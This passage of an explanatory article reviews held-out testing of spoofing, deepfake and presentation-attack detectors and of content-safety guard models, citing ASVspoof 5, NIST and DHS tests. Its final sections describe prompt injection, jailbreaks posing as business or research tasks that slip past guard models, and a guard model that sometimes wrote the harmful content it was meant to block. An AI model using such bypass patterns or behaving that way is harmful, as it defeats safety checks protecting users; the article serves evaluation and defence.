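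Thresholdout is poorly suited to held-out attacks because it saves its budget when known and hidden data give similar results, and a test with new attacks is meant to reveal a difference. A detector that accepts 1% of known attacks and 30% of new ones would use up some of the budget on every query, even if its developers had never overfitted. The proof still holds if the tester replaces the rate on known data with any other guess, so the team's previous score on the hidden test might work better. The budget would then fall only when the score changed by more than the threshold.

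### Coarse scores, caps and a final test

Most competitions use simpler rules, such as rounding the scores. A random list of verdicts on 10,000 recordings typically scores about half a percentage point above or below 50%, so a team that sees scores to the nearest thousandth of a point can easily pick out the lists that scored above 50% by chance. Blum and Hardt prove that this trick still works when every score is off by up to 1/√n, which is 1 point here. Rounding would have to be coarser than that to prevent it, which would hide many real improvements.

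A cap on submissions limits k directly. The table above suggests that a cap of 100 keeps the damage from this trick small for a test with 10,000 independent cases, provided teams can't open extra accounts.

The strongest simple rule is to score the final entries once, on data that played no part in earlier scores. Because the teams fixed their detectors without feedback from this data, the first bound applies again, with k equal to the number of entries. For 60 entries and 10,000 independent cases, the bound is about 2 points. Kaggle does this by randomly splitting its test data into a public part for scores during the contest and a private part for deciding the winners.

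According to Wang and colleagues, ASVspoof 5 let teams submit up to four times a day during a progress phase and showed them results on a subset of the evaluation set. Teams could choose to post these results on an anonymised leaderboard. A team that used its full allowance for 30 days would have seen 120 scores, few enough to limit what it could learn about the evaluation set. In the evaluation phase, which lasted only a few days, each team made a single submission, which the organisers scored on the whole evaluation set. This prevented teams from entering many versions and keeping the best.

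However, the whole evaluation set included the progress subset, so the final score was partly based on recordings on which teams had already been scored. If the subset made up a quarter of the set and a team had made its error rate there look 4 percentage points better than it should, its final error rate would look 1 point better. Leaving out that quarter would have raised the random error of the final score by only about 15%, which seems acceptable for a test that uses only new recordings. The organisers could also have reported results on the remaining recordings separately.

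The second- and third-place entries in the open condition had minDCFs of 0.0936 and 0.0937, so even slight overfitting could have decided their order. Slight overfitting could hardly explain the much larger gap between the best entries and the baselines.

Even if the final score uses different recordings, a team can use its progress scores to adapt to any attacks that appear in both phases, and the improvement will carry over to the unused recordings. The final score would then be accurate for those attacks but overstate robustness to attacks in general. To prevent this, the organisers would have to keep some attacks out of the progress phase.

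### How much overfitting happens in practice?

The theory describes what a team could do in the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of what teams actually do, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting. It looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 percentage points, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the effects were typically below 1 point. One competition showed no sign of overfitting after more than 35,000 submissions, though its public test had about 249,000 cases.

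One exception was a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team placed first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other competitions with especially large gaps between public and private scores and attributes them to overfitting. However, Roelofs and colleagues found that the outliers in their own study usually had other faults, such as tiny test sets or different kinds of data in the public and private parts. They suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

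One of those outliers had about 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A spoofing test with half a million fakes from sixteen attacks has a similar structure, so its size alone gives little protection.

Real teams overfit much less than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt suggest one explanation, that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Another is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves fewer chance differences in score to exploit. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable at all. Their evidence isn't enough to tell, because Kaggle already limits submissions and decides the winners on private data, so teams had little to gain from overfitting to the public score.

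Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately removed that protection. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and, in each run, chose the best of 30 training settings using either the test set or separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and task in their main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of the models barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set. Models tuned on the test set had an unfair lead over models tuned on validation data, so the result is reassuring only if everyone follows the same rules. The experiment also covered only a single choice from 30 random settings, which is much milder than months of submitting and adjusting.

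### Publishing only the best score

Commercial AI leaderboards have given some developers more freedom than Kaggle does. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

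Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model inflates scores even if the versions are equally good. To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but a company could have published only the higher score. If 27 equally good versions had the same margin of error, and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

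On a fixed set of questions, the inflation from selecting the best-scoring version depends on how similar the versions are. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that in their examples, choosing among 27 related versions is like choosing among 5 to 19 independent ones, because related versions make many of the same mistakes. Outsiders usually know neither the number of versions nor their similarity, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead is no longer statistically convincing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of the 394 leads they checked between neighbouring models were too small to be convincing even with no hidden versions. Selection can therefore easily change a leaderboard's order, though that order is often unreliable even without selection.

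In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu et al. (2026) resample the test questions to estimate how much ranking inflates the scores. This correction is partial because it assumes a fixed group of models, so it can't account for versions that a company never disclosed or models that developers adapted to earlier scores.

### Scores for each attack

A team learns much more if the tester also reports an error rate for each attack. Suppose a test has sixteen attacks of equal size, and a countermeasure accepts 10% of the recordings from thirteen of them and 60% from the other three. Its overall attack acceptance rate is about 19%. With only that figure, the team can't tell which attacks the countermeasure accepts most often. With all sixteen rates, it can train on different speech synthesisers until the three high rates fall. If it gets those three down to 10%, the overall rate also falls to 10%, although the countermeasure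 may be no better against a seventeenth attack.

The leak is worse when there are few attacks, because each one makes up a large part of the test. With 1,000 attacks and the same proportion of difficult ones, fixing three would lower the overall error rate by only 0.15 points, so the team would need a more general improvement to lower it much. If the total number of recordings is fixed, having fewer attacks also means more recordings of each, so the error rate for each attack is more precise and the team can see the effect of smaller changes.

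In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied a related problem in which a benchmark reports several scores and users can weight them as they like. When a Ladder-like system reports a single score, a team learns something new only by setting a record. With many possible weightings, far more submissions can rank first under at least one of them. For a fixed number of scores, the test size needed for reliable results grows as log k in the worst case. Once the number of scores reaches about log k, the test size has to grow as √k, and the Ladder loses its main advantage.

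They also simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, using between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. The attacker combined two existing models by choosing at random which one answered each question, then used the feedback to select good combinations. When the attacker saw only new overall records, the final combination falsely came first in 49% of trials on average. When the attacker saw the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the average was 95%. The final combination never came first on fresh questions.

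These attacks are deliberate and use thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. In theory, the problem is also milder if users compare systems on one score at a time and never combine them. A submission cap like ASVspoof 5's would rule out attacks on this scale, but a team could still notice that its countermeasure fails on three of sixteen spoofing attacks. Organisers can avoid revealing this by giving teams only a pooled score during the challenge and publishing the results for each attack after the final submission.

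## How spoofing detectors scored on withheld attacks

After the challenge, the ASVspoof 5 organisers published results for each attack, which show which attacks the errors came from. Wang and colleagues report that the AASIST baseline had an EER over all attacks of 17.83% on the development set and 29.12% on the evaluation set. RawNet2, the weaker baseline, had 29.49% on the development set and 36.04% on the evaluation set.

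The evaluation set had new attacks, and most of its recordings were also encoded or compressed. On the unencoded recordings, AASIST had an EER of 25.28%. About two thirds of its rise in EER therefore occurred without encoding, and encoding accounts for the rest. RawNet2 had an EER of 32.33% on the same recordings, and encoding accounts for a little over half of its rise.

The part that encoding can't explain comes mainly from the adversarial filters. The table averages the EERs for individual attacks, using only unencoded recordings.

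| Attacks | AASIST | RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight development attacks | 18.2% | 30.8% |
| Nine evaluation attacks without filters | 15.9% | 25.4% |
| Seven evaluation attacks with filters | 31.4% | 38.4% |

The unfiltered evaluation attacks were no harder on average than the development attacks. This is less surprising given that the development attacks were also absent from the training set. The rise from 17.8% to 29.1% is therefore a difference between two groups of unfamiliar attacks, and it is little help in estimating how much worse AASIST does on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones.

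### The challenge entries

Most entrants did better than the baselines. The best EER was 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open condition, which allowed outside speech and pretrained models. In the full results that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, the median EER was much higher, at about 24% in the closed condition, not far below AASIST's 29%, and about 6.7% in the open condition. Of the 34 open entries, 22 had a lower EER than the closed winner.

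Team T47 seems to have entered the same system, without a foundation model, in both conditions. Its EER was 9.18% each time, which ranked second in the closed condition and 26th in the open one.

Nearly all the leading entries were ensembles, which combine the scores of several detectors. The open winner averaged the scores of six. A bank that needs an answer during a phone call may not be able to run that many, so the best scores somewhat overstate how well a detector it could deploy would perform.

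### The hardest attacks

In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was A19, which uses the old speech synthesiser MaryTTS. The easiest included A21 and A29, two modern systems that can clone a voice from a short sample. AASIST had an EER of 59.99% on A19 and 8.93% on A29. A19 was also the most effective of the sixteen attacks against the baseline speaker verification system, so a bank using both baselines would have had little protection from it.

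Like A12, A19 joins snippets of the victim's real speech, and a listener can hear the joins. But all the training attacks were neural synthesisers, so the closed-condition countermeasures had probably learned to detect traces that A19 doesn't leave.

In the open condition, A19 was among the easiest attacks to detect. Wang and colleagues credit foundation models with the general improvement in that condition, and such models may well detect unnatural joins. Outside training data is another possible explanation. The rules let open-condition teams use it, and the 2019 ASVspoof training set contains a MaryTTS attack, so A19 wasn't really held out for any team that trained on that set.

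The hardest attack in the open condition was A28, a publicly available version of the synthesiser YourTTS. The better half of the entries had a median minDCF of 0.33 on A28, while the winner's minDCF over all attacks was 0.075. Development attack A14 also uses YourTTS, but a contributor trained that version on the challenge's own data. AASIST had an EER of 1.18% on A14 and 23.17% on unencoded A28 recordings. The same design can therefore be easy or hard to detect depending on who trained it and on what data, so a list of the synthesisers that a detector can catch guarantees little.

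The entries' ranking also changed from attack to attack. None of the top three closed entries was consistently the best, and in several cases their order reversed, for example between A18 and A21. The speech filters that made A27 and A30 harder for most entries to detect made them easier for the closed winner. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that each system is overfitted to particular kinds of spoofing. Because the ranking varied by attack, the organisers' choice of attacks helped determine who won. Seven of the sixteen attacks had adversarial filters, and a test with only two such attacks might have produced a different order.

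### Neural compression

Encodec, alone or combined with MP3, was the hardest encoding in the test for the detectors. It is a *neural codec*, which uses a neural network to compress and rebuild sound. Telephone-quality codecs were the next hardest, and codecs that keep a wider range of frequencies were the easiest.

On Encodec recordings, the closed-condition winner had a minDCF of 0.35 and the next-best entry 0.55. The gap was smaller over the whole evaluation set, where the winner scored 0.244 and second place 0.266. Foundation models helped on Encodec too, but among the better half of the open-condition entries, the median minDCF was still 0.26 for Encodec, compared with below 0.2 for the other encodings.

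Detectors' errors may come more from rejecting genuine speech than from accepting fakes. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) trained a detector on the 2019 ASVspoof data and on extra fakes they made with 28 vocoders. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.17% on a sample of the ASVspoof 5 development set and 19.26% on a sample of the evaluation set. They found that the detector was almost perfect on every attack but did badly on genuine recordings, which they attribute to compression. An operator could lower the threshold to accept more genuine speech, but with an EER of 19%, the detector would then accept many fakes too.

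When Lopez and colleagues added Encodec recordings to a detector's ASVspoof 5 training data, its EER on the evaluation set fell only from 7.68% to 7.58%. Adding noise, echoes and other distortions instead lowered it to 3.57%, below the 5.56% of the best single detector they found reported from the challenge. This comparison slightly favors their detector, because they got the result after the challenge, when the evaluation labels were public and they could compare several versions on the same test.

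### The leading entries on other datasets

After the challenge, Wang and colleagues invited the five best open-condition teams to run their systems on other data. Four teams accepted, but the winner did not. Each system scored 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each of six datasets. Four of the datasets came from earlier ASVspoof challenges, and another, In-the-Wild, contains speech by 58 celebrities and politicians, taken from social media and video sites. The table gives the EERs.

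| System | ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2015 | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021, telephone | ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T36 | 3.37% | 10.8% | 16.27% | 15.73% | 11.57% | 14.71% |
| T27 | 3.30% | 10.4% | 17.33% | 18.7% | 10.63% | 13.37% |
| T23 | 4.23% | 12.3% | 16.73% | 13.13% | 14.87% | 10.2% |
| T43 | 4.33% | 10.6% | 26.63% | 25.57% | 14.2% | 6.85% |

Every EER outside ASVspoof 5 was above 10%, except T43's on In-the-Wild. On average, the EER was nearly four times as high as on ASVspoof 5. The result was much the same on all five other datasets, though they aren't fully independent because the 2019 and 2021 telephone tests share their attacks.

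Better attacks can't be the main reason. The 2015 attacks were nine years old at the time of the challenge, and the detector that Lopez and colleagues trained on the 2019 data and their own extra fakes had an EER of only 0.14% on the 2015 test. The 2015 and 2019 challenges both used studio recordings from a collection called VCTK, so that detector was tested on the kind of recordings it had been trained on. The four challenge systems had instead been developed for audiobook recordings made at home.

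But changing the source of the speech doesn't always do this much harm. The same detector from Lopez and colleagues did very well on the ASVspoof 5 development set, which also consists of audiobooks, and failed only on the evaluation set. Nobody has separated the effects of speakers, microphones, codecs and attacks well enough to predict which change will hurt a given detector.

Which datasets are hardest also depends on the detector. Wang and colleagues trained another countermeasure, built on wav2vec 2.0, with different combinations of ASVspoof training sets. When trained on the 2015 and ASVspoof 5 sets, it had an EER of 2.01% on In-the-Wild, far better than any of the four leading systems, but 12.18% on ASVspoof 5, far worse than all of them. Its EERs across 14 test sets ranged from 1.55% to 25.88%. More training data didn't reliably help, since adding the 2019 training set raised the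 EER over all the data from 12.65% to 14.09%.

ASVspoof 5 met most of the requirements for a held-out test, with new speakers, new attacks, hidden labels and a single final submission, but its scores were still a poor guide to performance elsewhere. T27's EER of 3.3% fairly summarizes how it handles those sixteen attacks on audiobook speech, but doesn't predict how well it would work on calls to a bank.

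The detectors' ranking also changes between test sets. T43 was the weakest of the four on ASVspoof 5 but the best on In-the-Wild, where its EER was about half of T27's. On the 2019 data, however, its EER was more than 9 points higher than T27's. A buyer would learn more from several held-out tests with different sources of speech than from one very large test, and would learn the most from a test on recordings of its own customers.

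### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Detectors of fake video had a similar experience several years earlier. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook (now Meta) ran on Kaggle and concluded in 2020, teams trained on clips of paid actors. According to Fortune (2020), the company hired more than 3,000 actors and made 115,000 ten-second videos, then altered about 85% of them. There were two tests:

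- The public test had 4,000 clips that Facebook had made, half of them deepfakes. As *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) explains, the people in it did not appear in the training data. Teams saw their scores on this test during the competition.
- The private test had 10,000 videos, again half deepfakes. Half of the videos came from the internet, and the rest were more clips of actors. Teams never had access to it, and Facebook ran their detectors on it to decide the winners.

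The best accuracy on the public test was 82.56%. The winning entry, by Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18% on the private test, where guessing would give 50%. That entry ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, so the two figures come from different entries. But Fortune reports that several entries exceeded 82% on the public test, so the winner's accuracy probably fell by about 17 percentage points.

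The other four winners had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard, according to Meta. This reshuffle is weaker evidence than it looks, because the leaders' scores were so close that a moderate change in the test videos could easily reorder them. Kaggle ranked entries by *log loss*, which averages −ln(p) over the videos, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Meta (2020) reported a final log loss of 0.42798 for the winner and 0.42842 for the runner-up, with tenth place 0.024 behind the winner. Across all submissions, entries with good public scores tended to have good private ones.

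Roughly 40% of the submissions had a higher log loss on the private test than a detector that gives every video a probability of 50%, which has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so many of these detectors may have been right more than half the time but given probabilities much too close to 0 or 1.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a newer contest with a steadier ranking. The organisers released the public test data 24 hours before the deadline and allowed each team one submission. Because a team could still have labelled the data by hand and trained on it, the organisers also ran the top teams' code on a private test that no team had seen. The ranking hardly changed, and they concluded that nobody had tuned on the public test. That conclusion is reasonable, but a stable ranking doesn't show that the detectors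 would work on fakes from other sources, because they might all get worse without changing rank.

### Laboratory tests of presentation attacks

A fraudster can also fool a face recognition system by holding up a photo of the victim or wearing a mask. Biometrics researchers call this a *presentation attack*, because the attacker presents something false to the camera. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test detectors of these attacks. It uses APCER for the share of attacks that a detector accepts and BPCER for the share of genuine attempts that it rejects.

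The standard has testers calculate the attack acceptance rate separately for each kind of object that an attacker might use:

APCER for one kind of attack = attacks of that kind accepted / attacks of that kind attempted

Suppose a detector accepts 10 of 1,000 printed photos and 30 of 50 silicone masks. Its pooled attack acceptance rate is only 3.8%, but the separate rates are 1% for photos and 60% for masks, so a fraudster who learns this will use a mask.

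Vendors commonly pay a commercial laboratory to run the test. One such laboratory, iBeta, tests products against three levels of attack and publishes only which ones pass. Paravision, which sells face recognition, says in *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* that a product must accept no attacks to pass, but is often allowed to reject up to 15% of genuine users. Many vendors don't reveal this rejection rate, so a buyer can't tell from a certificate whether a product rejects 0.1% of genuine users or 15%.

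Paravision also complains that the test is too easy to separate good products from very good ones. Its own product made no errors of either kind at iBeta's Level 2, but accepted 1.7% of attacks in a later US government test, described below. The company has an interest in promoting the later test because it did better than its rivals there, but the complaint is fair. The product and the attacks may both have changed between the tests, so the two results don't measure how much harder the second one was.

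### NIST's test of face detectors

In early 2023, NIST tested spoofing detectors without telling developers which attacks it had chosen. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 algorithms from 45 developers. The test used about 20,000 images and videos of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces, all kept on NIST's own computers. Every attack was already publicly known, so developers could have prepared for it. Each developer could submit up to two algorithms and received a report card after each, so they had little opportunity to tune on the results.

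Developers could enter two tasks. The first was to detect people impersonating somebody else, for example to get into a bank account. The second was to detect people trying to avoid recognition, for example at a casino. The table gives the lowest attack acceptance rate that any algorithm achieved on still images while rejecting 1% of genuine images.

| Attack | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
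| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 13% |
| Type 2 (undisclosed) | – | 12% |
| Type 3: flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 62% |
| Type 5 (undisclosed) | – | 0% |
| Type 6: protective face mask | – | 0% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 14% |
| Type 8: printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| Type 8, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Type 9 (undisclosed) | – | 5.2% |

These are the best results for each attack, and they come from different algorithms, so no single algorithm did this well on every attack. Ngan and colleagues found that only a small percentage of the algorithms had notable detection ability. Some of the zero error rates also come from few images. There were 207 images of silicone masks, so even with no errors the true error rate could plausibly be above 1%.

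Error rates on the harder attacks depended heavily on the threshold. In the evasion task, the best algorithm on Type 4 accepted 62% of attacks when it was limited to rejecting 1% of genuine images. Another algorithm could reduce attack acceptance to 1%, but only by rejecting 19% of genuine images. In the impersonation task, reaching the same 1% meant rejecting 20% of genuine images.

In the ordinary Type 8 images, the edge of the photo or tablet and the attacker's hands are usually visible. When NIST zoomed in until they were out of view, error rates rose for every algorithm, in some cases by a lot, as the two Type 8 rows show. The algorithms had evidently relied on these features to detect attacks, much as speech countermeasures had relied on silence. An attacker can hide the edge and hands by moving closer to the camera.

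Combining algorithms helps because different algorithms fail on different attacks. Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the combination beat the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation attack and most kinds of evasion.

After the test, NIST named only the attacks that several developers could already detect. Withholding the others keeps them usable for another round and avoids advertising them to fraudsters, but outsiders can't tell what Type 4 is or whether they should worry about it. The test also left out detectors that ask the user to blink or turn their head, detectors that use special sensors, and *injection attacks*, in which a fraudster feeds fake video into the software without using the camera. Many deepfake attacks on remote identity checks would be injection attacks.

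### The Department of Homeland Security's tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests complete identity-checking products. Its latest round, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, covered 12 passive systems, which only analyse images, and 6 active ones, which involve the user. DHS set its pass marks in advance and in 2026 published the results without naming the vendors.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the twelve passive systems met the minimum standard for how often they rejected genuine users, but only one met the standard for how often it accepted attacks. That system, Paravision's, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six active systems met the minimum standard for accepting attacks. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because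 DHS tested the active systems with live users and gave the passive ones images it had already collected.

Because the results are anonymous, the public mostly learns about individual products from vendors that did well and choose to identify themselves. Their announcements can be accurate but omit important results. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) says that the company's active system was the only one of the 18 to accept no attacks. Biometric Update lists one active system with that result, which must be Identy.io's, and it rejected about 6% of genuine users, above the 5% limit.

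DHS sorted its attacks into classes A, B and C. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the vendor Aware's active system blocked every attack in classes A and B, while its passive system blocked every attack in class C. If only Identy.io's system stopped everything, Aware's active system must have missed at least one attack in class C, and its passive system at least one in A or B. A buyer could not learn from either headline result which attacks are likely to get through.

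One vendor's results also changed between rounds. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports Idemia Public Security's claim that its detector caught every attack in an earlier DHS test. In the 2025 round, the company's active system accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. These rates still met all the minimum standards, and the company may have entered a different product. Either way, the earlier result did not prove that attacks would fail in the next round.

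Ordinary conditions can affect a detector's performance as much as the choice of attack. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), from DHS and the contractor SAIC, tested commercial detectors in dim light and with software that takes the picture automatically, and performance declined significantly in both cases. A bank whose customers take selfies at home in the evening should therefore ask for results under those conditions before relying on a score from a well-lit laboratory.

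## Withheld tests for content-safety classifiers

Whether a request is harmful is partly a matter of judgement, unlike whether a recording is fake. A test of a content-safety classifier therefore needs new attacks and labels from a different source than the training labels.

### How developers train the classifiers

Developers rarely have enough real attacks to train on, so they generate their own. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the AI company Anthropic does it:

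1. The developers write a list of rules on what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with buying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software translates and rewords this material and disguises some of it with known jailbreak techniques.
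4. A language model receives descriptions of known techniques and writes further attacks.
5. The developers add harmless requests from contractors, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block too much.

A large set of generated attacks can have little variety. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as email and web search, to resist *prompt injection*. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. A second model wrote the training attacks, which converged on two templates. The agent became better at resisting attacks like those, but the success rate of attacks from an unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

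Labels have similar problems. Developers often take them from public collections or have a language model assign them, and the model's verdicts depend on its instructions. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, asked one language model to spot injected instructions, using four differently worded prompts. With one wording, the model caught 11% of the injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless texts, while with another it caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists prompts from public benchmarks whose labels seem wrong, including a label that counts "wipe out the competition" as harmful.

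If the tester uses the same judge that supplied the training labels, a classifier that has learned the judge's mistakes will be marked correct when it repeats them. So will a product that has a copy of the judge built in. New attacks won't expose these errors unless a different judge labels the attacks.

### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Researchers call language models that serve as content-safety classifiers *guard models*. The weakest kind of held-out test for them splits one collection of prompts in two. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that learned rules from 260 prompts in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and was then tested on the other 260. One request got through in each half, so the measured gap between familiar and new prompts was zero. But the two halves share a style, so this result is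 weak evidence about other attacks. The learned rules stopped only 178 of the 260 new prompts, and a slower check on the chatbot's responses caught 81 more. The filter wrongly blocked 6 of 260 harmless prompts.

Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations and tested them on whole collections of prompts left out of training. The experiment used 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections. Fomin measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. When training and test prompts came from the same collections, the AUC was 0.996, so the classifier ranked about one pair in 250 in the wrong order. When the test collection was left out of training, the AUC fell to 0.912, or about one wrong pair in 11. The drop was between 8 and 17 percentage points for all four language models that Fomin compared.

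One possible reason is that the classifiers had learned to recognise collections. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. Six of the collections contain only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so a detector that recognises one of these can label the prompt from that alone, much as detectors could use silence to identify fakes in ASVspoof 2019. However, when Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUC barely changed. Other features may have carried the same information, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts caused the drop.

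Performance on a new collection was also hard to predict. The classifier caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench when each was held out. Harmless text needs to be held out as well. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of one unfamiliar collection of ordinary questions and instructions, but 17.4% of emails from the energy company Enron.

Fomin also ran two of Meta's guard models on the same data. The table shows the share of each kind of attack caught by those models and by Fomin's own classifier, with the classifier's threshold set to make its genuine rejection rate similar to LlamaGuard's.

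| Prompts | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Fomin's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Injected instructions | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100.0% | 15.2% | 68.7% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Meta trained LlamaGuard to detect harmful content, so its poor results on injected instructions reflect its purpose as much as any failure to generalise. The comparison may also overstate the performance of Meta's models, because the test prompts are public and Meta's developers could have trained on any of them. Only Fomin's classifier is certain not to have been trained on the test collection.

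In Young's test of ten guard models on newly written prompts, described earlier, the models together let through 87% of 28 requests that posed as business tasks and 74% of 47 that posed as research. Young had expected both styles to work. The models let through only 8% to 24% of prompts from JailbreakBench's categories.

Some of the guard models also failed to give a verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B let 12.5% of harmful prompts through but correctly flagged only 49.9%. Its other replies presumably could not be read as verdicts. Young found that in about 11% of cases the model answered as a chatbot would, sometimes writing the harmful content it was supposed to block. An operator has to decide whether an unreadable reply blocks the request or lets it pass, and a test report should give the error rates under that rule.

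*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that they differed widely in how they traded off missing harmful prompts against flagging safe ones. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. Performance fell most on harmful requests written in code, whether the guard models were classifying the prompt, the chatbot's reasoning or its final response.

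Classifiers don't always fail on new attack families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested AdvGuard, a narrower classifier that detects attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. In each of four rounds, the researchers left one family of attacks out of training and tested AdvGuard on it. AdvGuard caught at least 99.9% of the attacks every time and flagged none of roughly 1,000 harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts used in training and testing came from the same pool, which AdvGuard may have partly learned to recognise. A test with harmless prompts from elsewhere would be more convincing.

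### Wrongly blocked harmless requests

A guard model's genuine rejection rate depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. On one set of prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) used harder prompts, which were harmless but contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Its guard model, trained on a different public collection, wrongly blocked 4.8% of them.

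The most useful figures for an operator come from real traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that one version of their classifiers raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's chatbot by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 extra refusals a day for a service with a million daily requests. The traffic was unlabelled, so a few of those refusals may have been correct. The 4.8% above can't be scaled up in the same way, because most users' requests don't contain alarming words.

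A detector that misses most attacks can easily have a low false-positive rate. Fomin tested two other detectors of injected instructions. One wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught 8% of the injected instructions. The other caught nearly every attack but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

*SelfGrader* (2026) reports the share of attacks that get past the guard model separately from the share that get past both the guard model and the chatbot, because a chatbot may refuse attacks that its guard model misses. The MLCommons benchmark measures only whether the whole system gives an unsafe response. Its first full version tested eight open-weight chatbots, so its results are not error rates for any particular classifier.

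Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 practice prompts on twelve chatbots. They kept prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two chatbots, then took the 75 in each hazard category that most chatbots had handled safely. Two reviewers chose 24 short, clear prompts from each of the 11 categories, for a total of 264. Because these prompts aren't a random sample of harmful requests, the unsafe-response rates apply only to this set.

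Each system received the prompts in plain form and disguised by the private jailbreak attacks. Language-model judges marked a response unsafe if it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gave practical help with it. Maple and colleagues left one of the twelve attacks out of the analysis after finding that the judges couldn't assess it properly. The *Resilience Gap* is the difference that the disguise makes:

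Resilience Gap = unsafe-response rate with attacks − unsafe-response rate without attacks

The table gives the overall result and four of the eleven hazards.

| Hazard | Without attacks | With attacks | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
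| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

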